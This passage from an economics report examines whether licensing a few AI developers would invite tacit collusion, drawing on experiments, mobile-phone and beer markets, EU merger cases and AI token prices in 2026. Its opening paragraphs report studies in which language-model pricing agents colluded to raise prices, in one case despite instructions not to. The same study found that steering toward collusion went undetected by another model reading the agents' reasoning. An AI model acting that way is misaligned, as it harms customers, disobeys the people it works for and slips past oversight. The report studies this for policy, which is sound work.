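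Differences between the agents often weakened collusion. When a patient agent faced one instructed to maximise only immediate profit, the price was 10 per cent above the competitive level instead of 22. It was 7 per cent above when only one of the two agents could see its rival's past prices. When a language model faced a simpler program that learned by trial and error, prices never settled. A large and a small version of the same model still raised the price by 21 per cent, but took more than twice as long. The larger one set a steady price, and the smaller one came to follow it.

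The results also depend on the model. Two patient agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini charged an average of $2.31, well above the monopoly price. By the paper's demand formula, their profits were only about 7 per cent higher than under competition, while the monopoly price would have raised them by about 50 per cent. When the same agents were also told to avoid collusion, they charged $1.04, barely above cost.

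That remedy does not always work. *Position* (2026), a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that agents running on DeepSeek-R1 colluded even when told not to. It also reports that researchers could steer the agents towards collusion or competition without another model being able to detect this in the agents' written reasoning. The paper therefore calls for regulators to certify pricing agents by testing how they behave in realistic markets. Keppo and colleagues used a different model and different instructions, so both results can be right. Even so, a regulator could not assume that one sentence in a prompt would keep an agent competitive.

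AI agents also collude when they choose quantities. In the main text of *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) report that prices sometimes reached twice the non-collusive level; the abstract gives a higher figure. In markets with firms of different sizes, the larger firms' agents held back output, while some small firms' agents produced at least as much as they would have without collusion. When the researchers made a few of the largest firms choose whatever output was most profitable given recent market results, the price returned to the non-collusive level. A regulator using a similar rule to force rivalry among AI developers would need to know their costs and customers well enough to check that they were complying.

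Frontier developers could easily let their own models set prices. Keppo and colleagues mention that Anthropic has already let Claude do so in a small shop. If several developers priced access to their models this way, each would probably use its own model, so the agents would differ. But they would all be language models with similar commercial goals, and they could all see the same public price lists. That makes them more like the large and small versions that colluded than the mismatched pair that did not. At one price change a day, the 195 rounds that two agents needed would take about six and a half months.

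### From student sellers to AI developers

Participants in Fonseca and Normann's experiment earned about £14 for an hour and could not identify themselves to one another. AI executives have far more at stake, know their rivals and can follow their public statements for years, all of which could make coordination easier. Experience may also change how much the number of sellers matters. Hanaki and Masiliūnas cite a quantity-setting experiment in which pairs colluded more often than groups of three, but the difference was not statistically significant when the participants were managers.

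Most of these experiments also keep the same group of sellers throughout. A fixed number of licences would have a similar effect, so the results may apply better to licensed developers than to most companies. They would apply less well if customers could turn to an unlicensed model.

Laboratory markets probably make collusion look easier than it would be for AI developers, because the goods are so simple. Sellers usually choose one price or quantity per period for a product that never improves, so they never have to decide whether to treat a rival's improved product as a price cut.

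## Licensed and concentrated industries with two, three and four firms

Mobile telephony is the closest precedent for licensing a few AI developers. Phone networks need scarce radio spectrum, so governments issue a few licences and rely on the holders to compete. Some countries began with two or three operators and later let in another, while mergers elsewhere reduced the number, so economists can compare prices with different numbers of operators.

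To judge whether the operators colluded, however, economists also have to estimate cost and demand, and different estimates from the same data can give different answers.

### Two licences in each American city

In the 1980s, the US Federal Communications Commission licensed two cellular companies in each metropolitan area. Some states capped prices, but regulators did not impose most of the controls usual for a monopoly, because they believed that two firms would compete enough to prevent collusive pricing. *Collusive Conduct in Duopolies* (Parker and Röller, 1994; final version 1997) found that cellular prices were significantly above the level that two firms would charge without colluding.

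*Market Conduct and Endogenous Lobbying* (Duso and Jung, 2003) reuses Parker and Röller's data and describes them in detail. The data cover 122 metropolitan markets from 1985 to 1988. The price is the monthly bill for 500 minutes of calls on an operator's cheapest plan. Output figures were unavailable for most markets, so the number of antenna sites serves as a proxy for quantity. Each market began with one operator and later gained a second, so the researchers could compare monopoly with duopoly.

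The method estimates how demand responds to price and how costs vary with things like wages and rents. It then finds the value of θ, the conduct parameter, that best fits

price − marginal cost = θ × (fall in price when one more unit is sold) × (total quantity sold).

To sell one more unit, a monopolist must slightly lower the price of everything it sells. It takes all of that loss into account, so its θ is 1. Each of two equal firms that are not colluding considers only the loss on its own half of the market, so its θ is 1/2. If price equals marginal cost, θ is 0. The method can be checked using the months when a city had only one operator, for which θ should be 1. Duso and Jung found that the data were consistent with this.

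For the months with two operators, they estimated a θ of 0.76, which they describe as similar to Parker and Röller's original result. But the estimate was too imprecise to rule out either a full cartel or a duopoly without collusion.

A year later, the same two economists, Jung and Duso (2004), reached a different conclusion from the same markets in *Product Market Competition and Lobbying Coordination in the U.S. Mobile Telecommunications Industry*. They modelled state price caps and the operators' campaign contributions together with prices. They estimated a θ of about 0.5, the value expected from two firms that don't collude, and could rule out a cartel. They acknowledge that this contradicts Parker and Röller.

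The estimates are easier to compare as prices. In the quantity-setting example used earlier, where cost is 20 and the monopoly price is 70, they would give the following results:

| θ | Source or meaning | Price in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Price equals marginal cost | 20 |
| 0.50 | Two firms without collusion; Jung and Duso's main estimate | 53 |
| 0.64 | Jung and Duso, taking lobbying as given | 59 |
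| 0.76 | Duso and Jung | 63 |
| 1 | Monopoly or full cartel | 70 |

If the estimate of 0.76 is right, the operators' price was about 60 per cent of the way from the non-collusive price to the monopoly price. If 0.5 is right, they were not colluding, but customers still paid far more than cost. Two licences therefore look like a poor choice on either estimate, and the dispute is mainly about whether collusion raised an already high price.

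Different cost estimates probably explain part of the disagreement. The 2003 paper estimates that marginal cost fell as a network grew, whereas the 2004 paper estimates that it rose. Neither paper had direct data on marginal cost, and θ depends on the gap between cost and price. Jung and Duso also concede that the method may have little statistical power when firms' decisions are linked over time, as they are under tacit collusion.

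A regulator would find θ harder to measure for AI developers than for cellular operators in the 1980s. The cellular operators sold much the same service throughout the period, and there were 122 separate cities to compare. AI developers sell changing products in what is largely one international market, and their cost of processing a given amount of text can fall quickly. A price that fell by half could still be collusive if costs had fallen by more.

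### Meeting the same rivals in many markets

Prices varied considerably between cities, even though each had the same number of licences. Parker and Röller attribute much of the non-competitive pricing to cross-ownership and multi-market contact.

Cross-ownership means companies own stakes in one another. A company that owns a fifth of its rival bears a fifth of any loss it causes that rival, so it has less to gain from cutting its price. The same concern can arise when AI developers share investors.

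Multi-market contact means that the same companies compete in several markets. Two cellular operators might face each other in a dozen cities, and a price cut in one could lead to retaliation in all of them. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, worked out when this makes collusion easier.

Adding identical markets does not make collusion easier, because the punishment for cheating and the temptation to cheat grow in proportion, just as they do when a single market grows. Neubauer (1999) explains in *Multimarket Contact, Collusion and the Internal Structure of Firms* that multimarket contact matters when the firms or the markets differ, or when serving one market affects the profit from serving another.

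Suppose the two sellers from the first example have a discount factor of 0.6 and also meet in a second market, which starts at the same size but shrinks by a quarter each period. In the stable market, holding the high price is worth 125 to each seller, compared with 100 for undercutting. In the shrinking market, holding the high price is worth only about 91 because future profits are smaller, so collusion there would fail on its own. But if each seller threatens to retaliate in both markets, holding both prices is worth about 216 and undercutting in both is worth 200, because the extra incentive to collude in the stable market more than covers the shortfall in the shrinking one.

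AI developers compete with each other in many markets, including consumer subscriptions, coding tools, sales to businesses and government contracts. A large government contract might come up only once every few years, which would make collusion hard if developers competed only for those contracts. But a developer might hesitate to bid low if its rivals could respond by cutting subscription prices the next day. A regulator that assessed each product separately could therefore wrongly conclude that collusion was impossible in some markets.

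Busse (2000), in *Multimarket Contact and Price Coordination in the Cellular Telephone Industry*, notes that earlier studies had confirmed that multi-market contact is linked to higher prices, but had largely left open how the firms coordinated. That question matters for AI developers because their markets differ much more than phone services in two cities do. A developer would have to recognise that a rival had cut its subscription price in response to a low bid for a government contract, and might just as easily mistake the cut for an ordinary promotion.

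Companies also compete for political favours. Duso and Jung found that competition between cellular operators was stronger in states where the operators gave more to political campaigns. They think that operators able to coordinate on both prices and political contributions may have given less because they stopped competing for favours. The evidence is weak, because the effect was statistically significant only when they allowed for competition also influencing contributions. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat heavy lobbying by AI developers as a sign that they are colluding on price.

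### When another licence comes into use

The American duopolies ended in the 1990s, when companies offering a newer kind of mobile service entered. *The Effect of Entry and Market Structure on Cellular Pricing Tactics* (Seim and Viard, 2004) compares the calling plans that the original operators offered in 1996, before the entrants were competing with them, and in 1998. The number of entrants differed between cities, partly because some winning bidders had gone bankrupt and left their licences unused, and because networks took longer to build in some places than in others. The original operators increased the variety of their plans more in cities where more companies entered.

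An AI licence could go unused in the same way. A licensed company might be unable to pay for its next training run, or might fall too far behind to attract the leaders' customers. If an authority issued four licences, the market could then have only two or three competitors.

France is the clearest example of how a fourth mobile operator can change competition. Three companies ran the country's mobile networks until 2012, when Free Mobile entered with cheap plans. The incumbents responded with low-price brands of their own. Economists call these fighting brands, because they let an established company compete with a cheaper rival without lowering the price of its main brand.

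The incumbents could have launched such brands earlier. A cheap brand attracts customers from rivals, but some of the company's existing customers also switch to the less profitable plan, which economists call cannibalization. Suppose that each of three operators has 100 customers and earns 10 from each. If one launches a cheap brand that earns 4 per customer, 20 of its own customers switch, costing it 6 each, or 120 in total. It also wins 40 of its rivals' customers, which brings in 160, so it gains 40 overall. If all three launch cheap brands, none wins customers from the others, and each loses 120. All three earn more if none launches than if they all do, but each would gain by being the only one to launch.

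Now a fourth operator enters and would take those 20 price-sensitive customers anyway. Holding back a cheap brand no longer protects an incumbent's profit on them, and launching one lets it keep some of them. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how entry can end an understanding that the incumbents had sustained.

Bourreau, Sun and Verboven (2021), in *Market Entry, Fighting Brands, and Tacit Collusion*, tested this explanation with a model of demand and competition in the French market. They found that the incumbents' launches of cheap brands were consistent with a breakdown of what they call tacit semi-collusion, in which companies restrict their range of products together but do not necessarily collude on price. They found it difficult to explain the launches by the alternative, that the incumbents had not colluded and cheap brands became worth launching only once Free Mobile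 had entered.

The evidence for this is indirect because it depends on the model's estimates of what each company would have earned if it had chosen differently. The economists wrote in their 2018 draft that only a breakdown of tacit collusion could explain the launches, but the published article makes a weaker claim.

Customers gained considerably from Free Mobile's entry, mostly because it gave them more choice. According to the American Economic Association, only 18 per cent of their gains came from stronger price competition. Microeconomic Insights' *Fighting brands, competition, and consumers* reports that society as a whole also benefited, even after subtracting the incumbents' lost profits.

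A regulator that looked only at prices would have missed most of this harm. AI developers could hold back in a similar way by not offering a cheaper model that would be good enough for many customers of their expensive one. The French case suggests that three companies can do this for years, at least when the technology is stable enough for each to know what the others could launch. It does not show that any fourth company would have ended it. Free Mobile entered at the cheap end of the market and had no high-paying customers to lose, but a fourth AI developer with the same business model as the other three might hold back too.

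The operators' history may also have helped. In 2005, the French competition authority fined the same three companies for exchanging sales figures and agreeing to stabilise their market shares. In Fonseca and Normann's experiment, sellers who had been able to talk kept charging more after the conversations stopped. The French operators may likewise have learned what to expect of one another during the earlier agreement. If so, they are a less reliable guide to how three companies that had never colluded would behave.

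### Prices and investment with three operators instead of four

A government choosing between three licences and four can draw on evidence from mobile markets. Genakos, Valletti and Verboven (2018), in *Evaluating market consolidation in mobile communications*, compared mobile operators' prices and accounts across 33 mostly wealthy OECD countries from 2002 to 2014. In more concentrated markets, customers paid more and each operator invested more. The results for total investment were inconclusive.

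Estimates based on these patterns suggest that a merger turning four equal operators into three would raise average bills by 16.3 per cent and each operator's investment by 19.3 per cent, compared with no merger (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2017). These figures are for a typical, hypothetical merger, so a real one between unequal companies could have quite different effects.

The higher bills are not evidence of tacit collusion, because ordinary market power could produce an increase of roughly the same size. In the quantity-setting example, the price without any collusion rises by 12.5 per cent, from 40 with four firms to 45 with three. A licensing authority can use Genakos and colleagues' estimate to judge what customers might lose with one operator fewer, but not to identify the cause.

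The usual argument for having fewer operators is that it encourages investment, which would be a strong argument in AI, where a single data centre can cost billions of dollars. But if four companies became three and each invested 19.3 per cent more, total investment would still fall by about a tenth. Each would have to invest a third more to keep the total the same. Genakos and colleagues' direct estimate of total investment is too uncertain to confirm such a fall, but it does not clearly support the claim that mergers increase the total either.

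Whether the total or the amount per company matters more depends on what the investment is for. Customers who want plenty of computing capacity at a low price benefit from a higher total. The size of the largest training run depends more on what one company can spend, so an industry with fewer licences could produce more powerful models even if it invested less in total. A government that issued licences to slow the most dangerous work might see this as a reason to license more companies. Phone networks offer little guidance here, because an operator that invests more usually improves its coverage or speed without creating a new kind of risk.

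### Beer and small-town dentists

Joint ventures, like licences, can leave an industry with a few large firms. In 2008, Miller and Coors, then the second- and third-largest brewers in the United States, combined their American operations in a joint venture called MillerCoors. That left two very large brewers, MillerCoors and Anheuser-Busch, alongside importers and many smaller companies.

In *Understanding the Price Effects of the MillerCoors Joint Venture* (2017), Nathan Miller and Matthew Weinberg found that retail prices rose abruptly for both large brewers soon after the venture. A merged company has an ordinary reason to raise prices, because some customers who leave one of its brands will buy another of its brands. Its rival can then raise prices a little too, since its customers have fewer cheap alternatives. Miller and Weinberg estimated the size of these ordinary effects and found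 that they could not explain the increase. Prices were 6 to 8 per cent higher than they would have been if the brewers had competed independently after the joint venture.

Of these studies, this one gives perhaps the best evidence that losing one major competitor can lead to tacit collusion as well as ordinary market power. It also suggests that small rivals do not necessarily prevent collusion. A few licensed AI developers might similarly face smaller companies selling less capable models. The more customers regarded those models as a real substitute, the more the smaller companies would restrain prices. But beer changes little from year to year, so brewers can recognise and maintain a common price level more easily than AI developers could.

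The study shows what happened when three large firms became two, but a government also needs to know when adding another firm stops making much difference. Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss addressed this in *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets* (1991), using businesses such as dentists, plumbers and tyre dealers in isolated American towns. They looked at how large a town had to be to support one firm, two firms, and so on, which they could do without knowing the firms' prices or costs.

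Suppose a town of 2,000 people is just large enough for one dentist. If a second dentist had the same costs and no effect on prices, a town of 4,000 could support two. If competition reduced the profit from each patient, two dentists would need more people, perhaps 5,000, or 2,500 each. If three needed 7,800 and four needed 10,400, each dentist would need 2,600 people in both cases, which suggests that the fourth had not reduced profit margins further.

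Bresnahan and Reiss found that almost all the change in competition came when the second or third firm entered. Once a market had between three and five firms, the next entrant had little effect on competition. This resembles the laboratory finding that adding a third seller matters more than adding a fourth.

However, their method detects when margins stop falling, which can happen while they are still high. It also relies on open entry. A dentist can move to a town where the existing ones are making good profits, so the number of dentists adjusts to demand. A cap on AI licences would prevent that adjustment, and there aren't hundreds of separate AI markets in which to observe the effect of adding a developer. The result therefore only weakly supports stopping at three licences, especially since the fourth operator in France changed the range of plans so much.

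### How many firms appear in collusion cases

Competition authorities make similar judgements when they review mergers. The European Commission can block a merger, or attach conditions, if it expects the remaining firms to collude tacitly. Its decisions therefore give some idea of how many firms it thinks can do so.

Davies and Olczak (2008), in *Tacit versus Overt Collusion Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*, searched more than 2,400 of the Commission's merger reports from 1990 to 2004. Only 62 mergers led to a serious discussion of tacit collusion. The Commission intervened in 25 of them, which covered 222 markets. It objected to likely tacit collusion in 29 of those markets and to the dominance of a single firm in 89.

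Nearly all of the 29 had two leading firms of similar size that would together hold most of the market. The sizes of the two largest firms alone predicted 79 per cent of the Commission's decisions in the 222 markets. If the largest firm had 45 per cent of sales, for instance, the predicted decision was an objection to tacit collusion only if the second had more than 35 per cent, and an objection to single-firm dominance if the second had less than 18 per cent. Between those figures, the prediction was no objection, apparently because the second firm was large enough to restrain the leader but too different in size to collude with it.

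These cases show what officials feared, but nobody knows whether collusion would have followed. Davies and Olczak ask whether the Commission was too cautious about alleging it. The Commission became more cautious after the merger rules changed in 2004. From then until mid-2007, it intervened in 13 comparable mergers covering 274 markets, but cited possible tacit collusion in only two of those mergers. One was T-Mobile's purchase of tele.ring, a smaller mobile operator in Austria, and even there the Commission said only that it could not rule out collusion.

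Davies and Olczak examined 41 cartels that the Commission prosecuted successfully between 1990 and 2006, with about six members on average. They compared the two largest members' shares with the pattern in the merger cases. Only five cartels resembled the markets where the Commission had feared tacit collusion. Eleven looked like markets with one dominant firm, and the other 25 would probably not have caused concern on either ground. Even fewer might have worried a merger official if the shares had been measured against the whole market. They are proportions of the cartel's own sales, which exaggerates how concentrated some of these markets were.

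The contrast fits Garrod and Olczak's later explanation of why larger or less equal groups form cartels. But the evidence on both cartels and tacit collusion is incomplete, because authorities don't catch every cartel and seldom have reason to investigate legal collusion.

A licensing authority that borrowed the Commission's approach would scrutinize two equally successful AI developers closely, and three or four much less. That would be reasonable if the companies never discussed commercial terms and could compete only on price. But the authority could easily miss the kind of restraint that Bourreau and colleagues found in France, where three operators of different sizes appear to have held off launching cheap brands until a fourth operator gave them a reason to do so.

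## Speed of retaliation, innovation and unequal strength among AI developers

AI developers replace their best models every few months, sell into a growing market and differ in strength, so collusion might be easier or harder for them than for the same number of brewers or phone companies. Ivaldi and colleagues give formulas for these three factors and for the speed of retaliation. All four formulas start from two sellers of an identical product, who can collude if their discount factor is at least 1/2.

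### How soon rivals can respond

A seller that undercuts its rival takes the whole market until the rival responds. If the response comes after T periods instead of one, the critical discount factor becomes

δ* = (1/2)^(1/T).

With monthly periods, the threshold is 0.50 for a response after one month, 0.79 after three months and 0.94 after a year. The same formula applies whether sellers compete only every T periods, as when a customer invites bids once a year, or sell continuously but can change prices only every T periods.

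Patient firms can meet even the highest of these thresholds, a discount factor of 0.94 a month, which corresponds to interest of about 6 per cent a month. In general, two sellers can collude as long as interest over the whole response time is less than 100 per cent. At 10 per cent a year, they can collude with a response time of up to a little over seven years.

Buyers can slow retaliation on purpose. Ivaldi and colleagues give the example of the US government, which bought vaccines in bulk to break collusion among its suppliers. Each order was larger, so a supplier gained more by undercutting the others. Orders were also less frequent, so the others had to wait longer to retaliate.

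A government could do the same with AI services by combining many agencies' orders into one contract. Suppose n colluding developers together earn 100 a year from their other customers, and the contract would bring an extra profit of S. A developer that undercuts the others gains their expected shares of the contract, (1 − 1/n)S, but loses 100/n in every later year. At 10 per cent interest, undercutting is profitable if S is more than 1,000 / (n − 1). The profit from the contract would have to exceed ten years of the industry's other profits with two developers, five years with three, and a little over three years with four. Bulk buying is therefore a weak remedy against two patient developers unless the government is their main customer, and it works better with more developers.

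AI developers can respond to ordinary price cuts much faster. They publish prices per million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and charge more for output than for input. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 for input and $40 for output, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version. Eight days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). OpenAI must have prepared the model long before, so the eight days do not measure its reaction time. But a developer can see a rival's new price on the day it appears and change its own within days, which makes collusion on list prices easier.

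Responding to a rival with a better model takes longer than cutting prices, but Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, noted that OpenAI had repeatedly released an update shortly after a rival took first place on a popular ranking. A developer with no improved model ready can still retaliate by cutting the price of its existing one, but how much that hurts the rival depends on how far behind the existing model is.

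### Price cuts and matching prices in 2026

List prices fell quickly in the second half of 2026. The table combines summer prices from Woolf's *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026) with November prices from TecAdmin and from Libnanews' *Costs of AI* (2026).

| Product line | Earlier list price (input / output) | List price in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Sol | $5 / $30 in June | $2 / $10 |
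| OpenAI Luna | $1 / $6 in June; $0.20 / $1.20 from 30 July | $0.10 / $0.50 |
| Anthropic Fable | $10 / $50 for version 5.1 | $8 / $40 |
| Anthropic Opus | $5 / $25 in July | $4 / $20 |
| Anthropic Sonnet | $2 / $10 in June, as a temporary launch price | $2 / $10 |

These are prices for successive versions, and most of the later versions were also better. A customer who needed only the June level of quality could therefore save more than the table shows.

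About a month after announcing Luna, its small model, OpenAI cut the price by 80 per cent. Woolf points out that without the cut, Luna would have done worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from China, on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost. Martindale (2026) also attributes the pressure on AI companies to falling token prices and competitive models in *AI companies are now racing to the bottom*.

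But costs may have fallen just as fast. Lazarevič's opinion piece *AI měla zdražit. Místo toho začíná cenová válka* cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023. Technical progress could explain much of that fall, so margins are better evidence of rivalry than prices. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra described competition as close to the textbook case in which price falls to cost, because many observers thought that the leading developers barely covered their variable costs. Margins that thin would be strong evidence of rivalry, but this assessment is two years old.

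Several prices also match exactly. In November, OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Sonnet both cost $2 for input and $10 for output. Google offered Gemini 4 Carbon at the same prices until the end of the month and planned to raise them to $4 and $20, the price of Anthropic's Opus. Every model from these three companies in TecAdmin's November list cost five times as much for output as for input, whereas OpenAI's ratio in June was six to one.

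Matching prices could come from rivalry or collusion. Rivals selling close substitutes have to match each other's prices, and firms that collude tacitly settle on an obvious common price. Prices here were mostly falling, which fits rivalry better. A price increase that the other developers matched without an increase in their costs would be more suspicious. But the shared ratio and round numbers would give developers an easy pattern to follow if they stopped cutting prices.

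List prices also don't reflect how many tokens a model uses. Lazarevič reports that Anthropic cut the price per token of Opus by 20 per cent, but that Anthropic says a typical task became about 40 per cent cheaper because the new version needed fewer tokens. A developer could therefore undercut its rivals while charging the same list price.

### A growing market

If demand grows at a rate g each period, the threshold becomes

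δ* = 1 / (2(1 + g)).

Market growth makes collusion easier because a seller that undercuts today gains share in a small market and loses its share of a larger one later. Growth of 25 per cent a period lowers the threshold from 0.50 to 0.40, while a decline of 25 per cent a period raises it to 0.67.

AI developers expect growth. Anthropic's computing commitments for the coming decade would make little sense otherwise. But the formula uses growth over one response time, so growth has little effect when rivals respond quickly. A market that doubles every year grows by about 6 per cent a month, which lowers the threshold only to 0.47 for sellers that respond monthly. A market also cannot keep doubling forever, and developers that expect growth to stop soon have less to lose from retaliation.

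Competition authorities have often taken the opposite view, that growth hinders collusion. In 1999, the European Commission blocked a merger between Airtours and First Choice, two British package holiday companies, partly because it thought demand was growing slowly and new firms would struggle to enter. A European court overturned the decision in 2002, finding that demand was growing strongly and that there were no significant barriers to entry.

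The disagreement is mostly about whether growth brings in new firms. In *Sustaining Collusion in Growing Markets*, Vasconcelos (2008) analysed two quantity-setting firms and a third that enters once the market is large enough to repay its entry cost. He found that the first two may be unable to collude at all before the third arrives, even when all three could collude perfectly afterwards. If one of the first two deviates, the return to normal competition lowers profits, so the third firm waits longer before entering. In the earlier quantity-setting example, two firms earn 1,111 each without collusion, while three colluding firms earn only 833 each. Deviating is therefore more attractive, because it delays the less profitable period that follows the third firm's entry.

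A cap on licences would remove that third firm. If no new developer could enter however large the market became, growth would only make collusion easier, and the Commission's usual assumption would be wrong for AI.

### Being overtaken and being driven out

Innovation works in the opposite direction. Suppose that in each period there is a probability ρ that one seller makes a breakthrough large enough to drive the other out of the market. The threshold becomes

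δ* = 1 / (2(1 − ρ)).

A seller has the same chance of making the breakthrough whether it keeps to the high price or undercuts, so the value of the breakthrough does not affect that choice. But retaliation matters only if it comes before a breakthrough, so the more likely a breakthrough is, the less a seller expects to lose by undercutting. The minimum discount factor that sustains collusion is 0.56 when ρ, the chance of a breakthrough in each period, is 0.1, and 0.67 when ρ is 0.25. When ρ reaches 0.5, no seller can be patient enough to collude. These thresholds are the same if the breakthrough comes from an outsider that replaces both sellers.

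Ivaldi and colleagues conclude that collusion is unlikely to be a significant concern in markets driven by innovation. Their formula supports this only if a breakthrough is likely before rivals can respond to a price cut, because ρ is the probability of a breakthrough within one period, the time rivals take to respond. The next table converts a yearly probability into thresholds for different response times.

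| Chance in a year that one seller drives out the other | δ* per year, if rivals respond yearly | δ* per quarter, if they respond quarterly | δ* per month, if they respond monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| 50% | 1.00 (no collusion) | 0.59 | 0.53 |

Two patient developers could still collude despite a 50% chance of ruin every year if each could respond to the other's prices within a month.

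The lead in AI changes so often that ρ is easy to overestimate. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests of language models, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, until February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models between then and June 2026. Their median time at the top was about seven weeks, and none lasted 100 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as a sign of much fiercer competition, but adds that the jumps in capability have become smaller.

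Not every change of leader is a breakthrough, so the count of changes doesn't justify setting ρ at 0.5 for every seven weeks and concluding that collusion is impossible. The count tracks models rather than companies. When o1 replaced o1-mini in December 2024, for example, OpenAI kept the lead, which the two models together held for more than six months. The count also includes changes too small to be statistically meaningful. ProPakistani reports that Claude Fable 5 passed GPT-5.5 Pro by one point in June 2026, but a later version of Epoch AI's scores, released with an analysis that *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced on 8 July, put GPT-5.5 Pro slightly ahead.

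Most importantly, a company that loses first place can stay in business. According to ProPakistani, Fable 5 gave Anthropic its first lead on the index since June 2024. Anthropic remained one of the strongest developers during its two years out of the lead. Google and OpenAI have also lost the lead, and all three companies released new flagship models in November 2026. None of these changes of leader counts as a displacement in the formula, so they don't show that ρ is high.

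Being overtaken matters much less for collusion than being driven out, as a simple example shows. Suppose two colluding developers split a profit of 100 each period, with 60 going to the one with the better model and 40 to the other. Each is equally likely to lead in any later period, and either could take the whole 100 by undercutting. The developer that is behind has the most to gain from this, 60, but would lose an average of 50 in each later period. It therefore holds the price if its discount factor is at least 0.55, only slightly above the threshold of 0.50 that would apply if the two always split the profit equally.

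Frequent overtaking probably hinders collusion mainly by making it hard to agree on prices. Developers have to work out what each new model should cost relative to the others. Because they have to do this every few weeks, even two developers patient enough to collude may fail.

### Stronger developers and mavericks

Lasting differences between firms can make collusion much harder. Suppose two sellers offer the same product to customers who buy 100 units a period and will pay up to $10 for each. One seller's cost is $2 a unit and the other's is $4. If they share the market equally at $10, the low-cost seller earns $400 a period. If it slightly undercuts its rival, it earns almost $800 for one period. Afterwards it can price just below $4, where its rival cannot profitably follow, and earn almost $200 a period.

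Retaliation therefore costs the low-cost seller only half its profit, and it colludes only if its discount factor is at least 0.67. The high-cost seller would lose everything, so 0.50 is enough for it. Ivaldi and colleagues express the threshold for the pair as

δ* = 1 / (2 − γ),

where γ is twice the difference in cost, divided by the low-cost seller's margin at the collusive price. Here γ is 2 × 2 / 8, or 0.5. If γ were above 1, the low-cost seller would earn more from competing than from an equal share of the collusive profit, and no amount of patience would make it accept one.

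The two sellers can make collusion easier by giving the stronger one more of the market. In the example, this lowers the threshold from 0.67 to 0.57. It cannot fall to 0.50, because the weaker seller also needs a large enough share to keep colluding. Firms that cannot talk to each other may struggle to find a division of the market that works for both.

A better product has the same effect as a lower cost. If both sellers had a cost of $2, but customers would pay $10 for one product and $8 for the other, the profits and thresholds would be the same as before.

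In Epoch AI's table from the summer of 2026, the five largest American developers had very unequal scores. Epoch AI finds that the leading score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, and the last column uses that rate to convert each gap into time.

| Developer | Best model in the table | Score | Range of uncertainty | Months behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 158–170 | 0 |
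| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 158–169 | less than 1 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 153–163 | 5 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 151–162 | 6 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 146–155 | 11 |

On these scores, collusion would have been easiest between OpenAI and Anthropic. But the ranking was soon out of date. By November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was ahead of Fable 5.2 on one of the tests Anthropic itself reported. The gap between developers also depends on the test. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Fable 5 nearly five points ahead of any other company's best model on its index, while Epoch AI scored it almost level with OpenAI's best model.

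Nobody can convert these scores directly into γ, because γ depends on how much more customers would pay for the better model. They might pay several times as much for a difficult programming task but nothing extra for summarising an email. If customers instead prefer different models for different tasks, the effect on collusion is ambiguous, because a price cut attracts fewer of a rival's customers but retaliation is also less effective.

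Unequal quality works against collusion most when the same developer stays ahead. A developer that is permanently cheaper or better has much less reason to fear retaliation than one that expects to lead for only seven weeks and could face retaliation in the eighth. Rapid overtaking weakens this effect because each developer gets a turn in the lead.

Computing capacity may be a more lasting difference. In the simplest case, two sellers have more than enough capacity between them but neither can serve the whole market alone. The threshold is then the larger seller's share of total capacity, so with capacities of 80 and 40 it is 0.67. The larger seller can take on more customers if it undercuts, and the smaller one has less room to retaliate. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an April 2026 finding that Google controls the most AI computing power, largely because of chips it designs itself.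 That could make Google the hardest of the five to deter from undercutting, if it has enough of that capacity free to sell its own models. However, if demand exceeded the whole industry's capacity, every developer could sell all its capacity at a high price without colluding.

A maverick is a firm whose costs, aims or impatience make it unwilling to join a collusive pattern. Ivaldi and colleagues show that the other firms can keep an impatient firm in by leaving it a larger share of the market, up to a limit. Suppose there are three sellers and two have a discount factor of 0.8. Each of those two needs at least 20 per cent of the market to keep to the high price, so they can offer the third at most 60 per cent. If the third has a discount factor below 0.4, that share is too small and collusion among the three fails. A maverick therefore has to be very impatient, or very different in some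 other way, to prevent collusion with patient rivals.

Meta looked like a maverick in 2024. Korinek and Vipra explain that it earned its money from advertising and could give away its Llama models without hurting its main business. Such a company has little to fear from a price war in AI models. But by April 2026, Epoch AI's table listed Meta's Muse Spark as a model that customers access through Meta's own service. A maverick can stop being one when its business changes, and Ivaldi and colleagues warn authorities to check whether its difference from its rivals is lasting.

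A July 2026 report in the Japanese trade publication クラウド Watch, *値下げ合戦の裏で「実は割高」に？*, names Meta, SpaceXAI (as some sources now call xAI) and OpenAI as the companies behind a round of token price competition. Meta and SpaceXAI were well behind on Epoch AI's index, and weaker developers have a reason to compete on price. But OpenAI also took part while at the top of the index, which suggests that price competition did not depend on a single unusual company.

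### What a licensing regime could change

A licensing regime could make developers more alike. If a government set a ceiling on capability and several companies reached it, none could offer a much better model than the others. In the earlier example, one seller's product was worth $10 to customers and the other's $8. A ceiling that brought both down to $8 would lower the threshold from 0.57 to 0.50, assuming the sellers could adjust their market shares. Replacing two equal sellers with three would raise it from 0.50 to 0.67. A ceiling could therefore cancel a little under half of the increase from a third licence.

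Common safety standards would probably have a smaller effect. Testing a model before release costs the same however many customers use it, so that cost does not change what a developer gains by undercutting its rivals. But safeguards that run on every request add to the cost of each sale. If one developer had been saving money by doing without them, a common rule would bring its costs closer to its rivals'.

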